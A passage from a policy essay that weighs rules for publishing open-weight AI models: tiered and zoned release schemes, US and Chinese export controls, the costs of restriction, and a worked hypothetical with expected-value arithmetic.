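Under tiered release, how widely a developer shares a model depends on how dangerous it is. Özcan and colleagues propose a version in which developers would still publish most models. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, developers would let only vetted researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them the weights.

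Government AI institutes would develop the thresholds and tests, because formal international standards take too long. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank where Özcan and colleagues work, cites the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as an example of how specialists could advise on new dangers. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to those models.

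When many vetted laboratories download a model, even a small risk of a leak at each one adds up. If 200 laboratories hold the weights and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 87%, and a single leak makes the model effectively open. A sandbox avoids this problem, but someone has to pay for the computers and supervise the users, and researchers cannot download the model to work on confidential data.

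Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, set out a more detailed scheme. The consultancy Concordia AI wrote it with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. They sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that other people have modified to cause harm. The developer publishes the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further protection. The developer releases the model in stages, limits access to approved users, or offers it through its own service while deciding about the weights.
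- **Red:** the model crosses a line for an unacceptable danger, for example in biology or hacking. The developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

The developer places a model by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues would judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could get from it after further training. They also want a lower capability threshold for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can monitor users and cut them off. The most skilled attackers matter even if the main worry is amateurs, because one expert team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone.

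It is sensible to include society's resilience, because a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous where companies install repairs quickly, and one that helps make viruses is less dangerous where laboratories screen DNA orders. But released weights become available everywhere at once. A model that one country could handle safely may do great damage in a country with poor hospitals, and a utilitarian has to count the people there equally.

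Tse and colleagues give no numbers for combining the four factors and ask for a holistic judgement. They also recommend lighter checks for models well behind the best closed ones. That makes sense if those models' abilities are harmless or already available to attackers. It could be a serious mistake if the best closed model is very dangerous and its safeguards work, because a model some way behind it might still be the most dangerous one an attacker could get.

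They cite Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as good practice, but Anthropic's researchers judged that the release had significantly helped malicious people. Two companies with opposite interests reached different conclusions about the same model, which is a good reason not to let the developer alone choose the zone.

Also unlike Greenblatt, Tse and colleagues don't count loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases it. Greenblatt set thresholds for AI research and self-replication largely because of that risk.

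### What restriction would cost

Brooks warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies depend on tools they can only rent from a few companies. Alexander shares some of this fear. He expects open weights to fail in the long run, but thinks their supporters deserve a chance to prove him wrong. If AI becomes necessary for most work, the owners of the few best models could raise prices, refuse customers or favour their political allies.

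The American government's order of June 2026 showed how quickly such users can lose access. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A business running an open-weight model on its own machines would have kept its access.

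The harm from this dependence is greater the further open models lag behind closed ones. Brooks observed in 2025 that American developers were converging on open models somewhat behind their best closed ones. If a rule kept that gap at several months, many users could fall back on an older open model when a provider failed them. But if it permanently blocked any model above a certain ability, the gap would grow every year until the open models were a poor substitute.

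Whoever applies the rule may also apply it badly. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, although it considers it unclear whether weights are speech under the US Constitution. A utilitarian can support these protections without settling the legal question. An official who must decide by a deadline, publish reasons and defend them in court will find it harder to block a model because a rival company or a politician dislikes it.

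Rules written in good faith can still favour large closed developers. Brooks points out that these developers can comply with licensing and liability laws more easily because they control how people use their models. Exempting small models, as Amodei suggests, protects startups and universities. But it does not help open developers whose models exceed the size limit, and Brooks fears that many would keep their models just below it.

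### Whether restriction can work

Restriction also does little good if someone else publishes an equivalent. Suppose five developers could build the same dangerous model, and each independently has a 50% chance of publishing it within a year. Without any rule, the chance that at least one does so is 97%. A rule that stops three of the five lowers it only to 75%, while stopping the other two as well would lower it to zero.

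Today those remaining developers would mostly be Chinese. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models come from China, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. He wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority. Such models could draw honest users away from less safe ones, but attackers could still use whichever model suits them.

US law has done little to restrict published weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain that a US rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but not published weights. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. The June 2026 order also covered only closed models, and it did not last. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the order was hard to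 sustain while comparable abilities remained available elsewhere.

Controls on chips and chipmaking equipment apply before anyone has trained a model. Amodei favours them partly because they slow the training of models outside American jurisdiction. Just Security agrees that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose costs and delays, but doubts that export controls can determine who leads in AI when developers around the world share and adapt open models. Chip controls also apply equally to a developer that would publish a dangerous model and one that would use the same chips for medical research.

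By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three major bills to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Such a regulator could stop an American developer from publishing weights, but it could not stop a Chinese developer from uploading them in China.

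The Chinese government could stop that developer, as Webster points out, but it has had reasons not to. Chinese companies gain users abroad by releasing open models, and Cheung and Wang add that these models help make up for China's shortage of computing power, since developers elsewhere improve them for free. Chinese banks, officials and soldiers can also run the models on secret data without relying on a foreign company that might cut them off. Webster thinks Beijing might add controls if someone demonstrated that AI could help create a dangerous pathogen, though these controls need not include a ban on publishing weights.

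Chinese scholars have proposed rules stricter than most of the Western ones. Cheung and Wang describe a scheme by Chen Bing of Nankai University, under which developers would register ordinary open models, submit advanced ones to a security assessment, and in principle keep the most sensitive ones closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make a biological or chemical weapon, or could be used to find weaknesses in computer systems. The second condition would probably rule out GLM-5.3 and many ordinary programming models, which find flaws in order to fix them.

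On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not foreign use of models through a Chinese company's interface. The draft therefore treats handing over a model differently from providing it as a service.

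However, its purposes are only partly utilitarian. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) cites a state-linked account that expects most AI technology to remain free to export. China would ban the export of large models trained on its "core data", but the ban would not cover a model trained entirely on public virology papers. The account also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly.

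China's draft shows that the government of a country with leading open-model developers is willing to control exports, but not that it would do so to protect foreigners from an epidemic. Amodei thinks some cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because an epidemic would threaten China too. Such cooperation is more plausible than cooperation on hacking tools, which governments also use against one another.

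### One model under each rule

In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished a model that trails the best closed models by six months. It is about as good at hacking as existing open models. In a trial with its safeguards removed, it made novices three times as likely to complete laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. No existing open model has this effect. The model speeds up AI research by a tenth and cannot keep itself running without people. Nobody has yet carried out a deadly attack with an open model.

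The developer estimates that publishing the model would add 27,400 years of healthy life. It also estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone would use the model to kill a million people, who would lose 40 years each. Removing the model's virology knowledge would reduce the benefit by 5% and the risk by 90%.

| Rule | Fact that decides the case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for demonstrated harm (the industry letter) | No attack has happened | Publish, unless a trial counts as a demonstration |
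| Mandatory testing (Amodei) | The trial found a dangerous ability | Withhold, or remove the virology first |
| Open unless the evidence is confident | The trial shows uplift, but the chance of an attack is a guess | Publish after an outside evaluation |
| Three thresholds (Greenblatt) | The model is below all three | Don't oppose release, but press for removal of the virology |
| First disaster (Alexander) | There has been none | Don't campaign against release |
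| Openness only after evidence of safety | Nobody has shown that the risk is under control | Vetted researchers or a sandbox |
| Green, yellow and red zones | The model helps novices more than existing open models do | Staged or limited release, or suspension if it crosses the biological red line |
| List of forbidden models (Huang) | The model could help someone make a biological weapon | Never publish the weights |
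| Highest expected value | The risk of 1 in 1,000 is above the threshold of 1 in 1,460 | Publish without the virology |

By the developer's estimates, publishing the complete model would lose an expected 12,600 years, while publishing it without the virology would gain about 22,000. Several of the other rules also allow publishing the version without the virology. Supporters of the rules disagree more sharply if removing the virology doesn't work and the developer must publish the whole model or nothing.

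If there is a 50% chance that a foreign developer will publish an equally good model the same day, half of the expected benefit and harm would occur anyway, so the loss from publishing the complete model falls to 6,300 years. The decision matters less, but withholding is still better. The chance that others will publish reverses this result only if attackers can find a substitute more easily than honest users can, which is the situation Commey's threshold describes.

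If the model could also copy itself and keep running without help, Greenblatt would probably oppose release. The advice to wait for a first disaster would still apply to hacking and terrorism, but Alexander makes an exception for AI takeover and might treat self-replication as part of that danger.

A regulator would also make mistakes. Blocking the complete model saves an expected 12,600 years, and wrongly blocking a harmless model of the same value loses 27,400. If the virology couldn't be removed, the regulator would do more good than harm only if it wrongly blocked fewer than about one harmless model for every two like this one. If it tried to block only models with a 1 in 100 chance of enabling such an attack, each correct decision would save an expected 372,600 years, and it could wrongly block 13 harmless models for each dangerous one and still do more good than harm.
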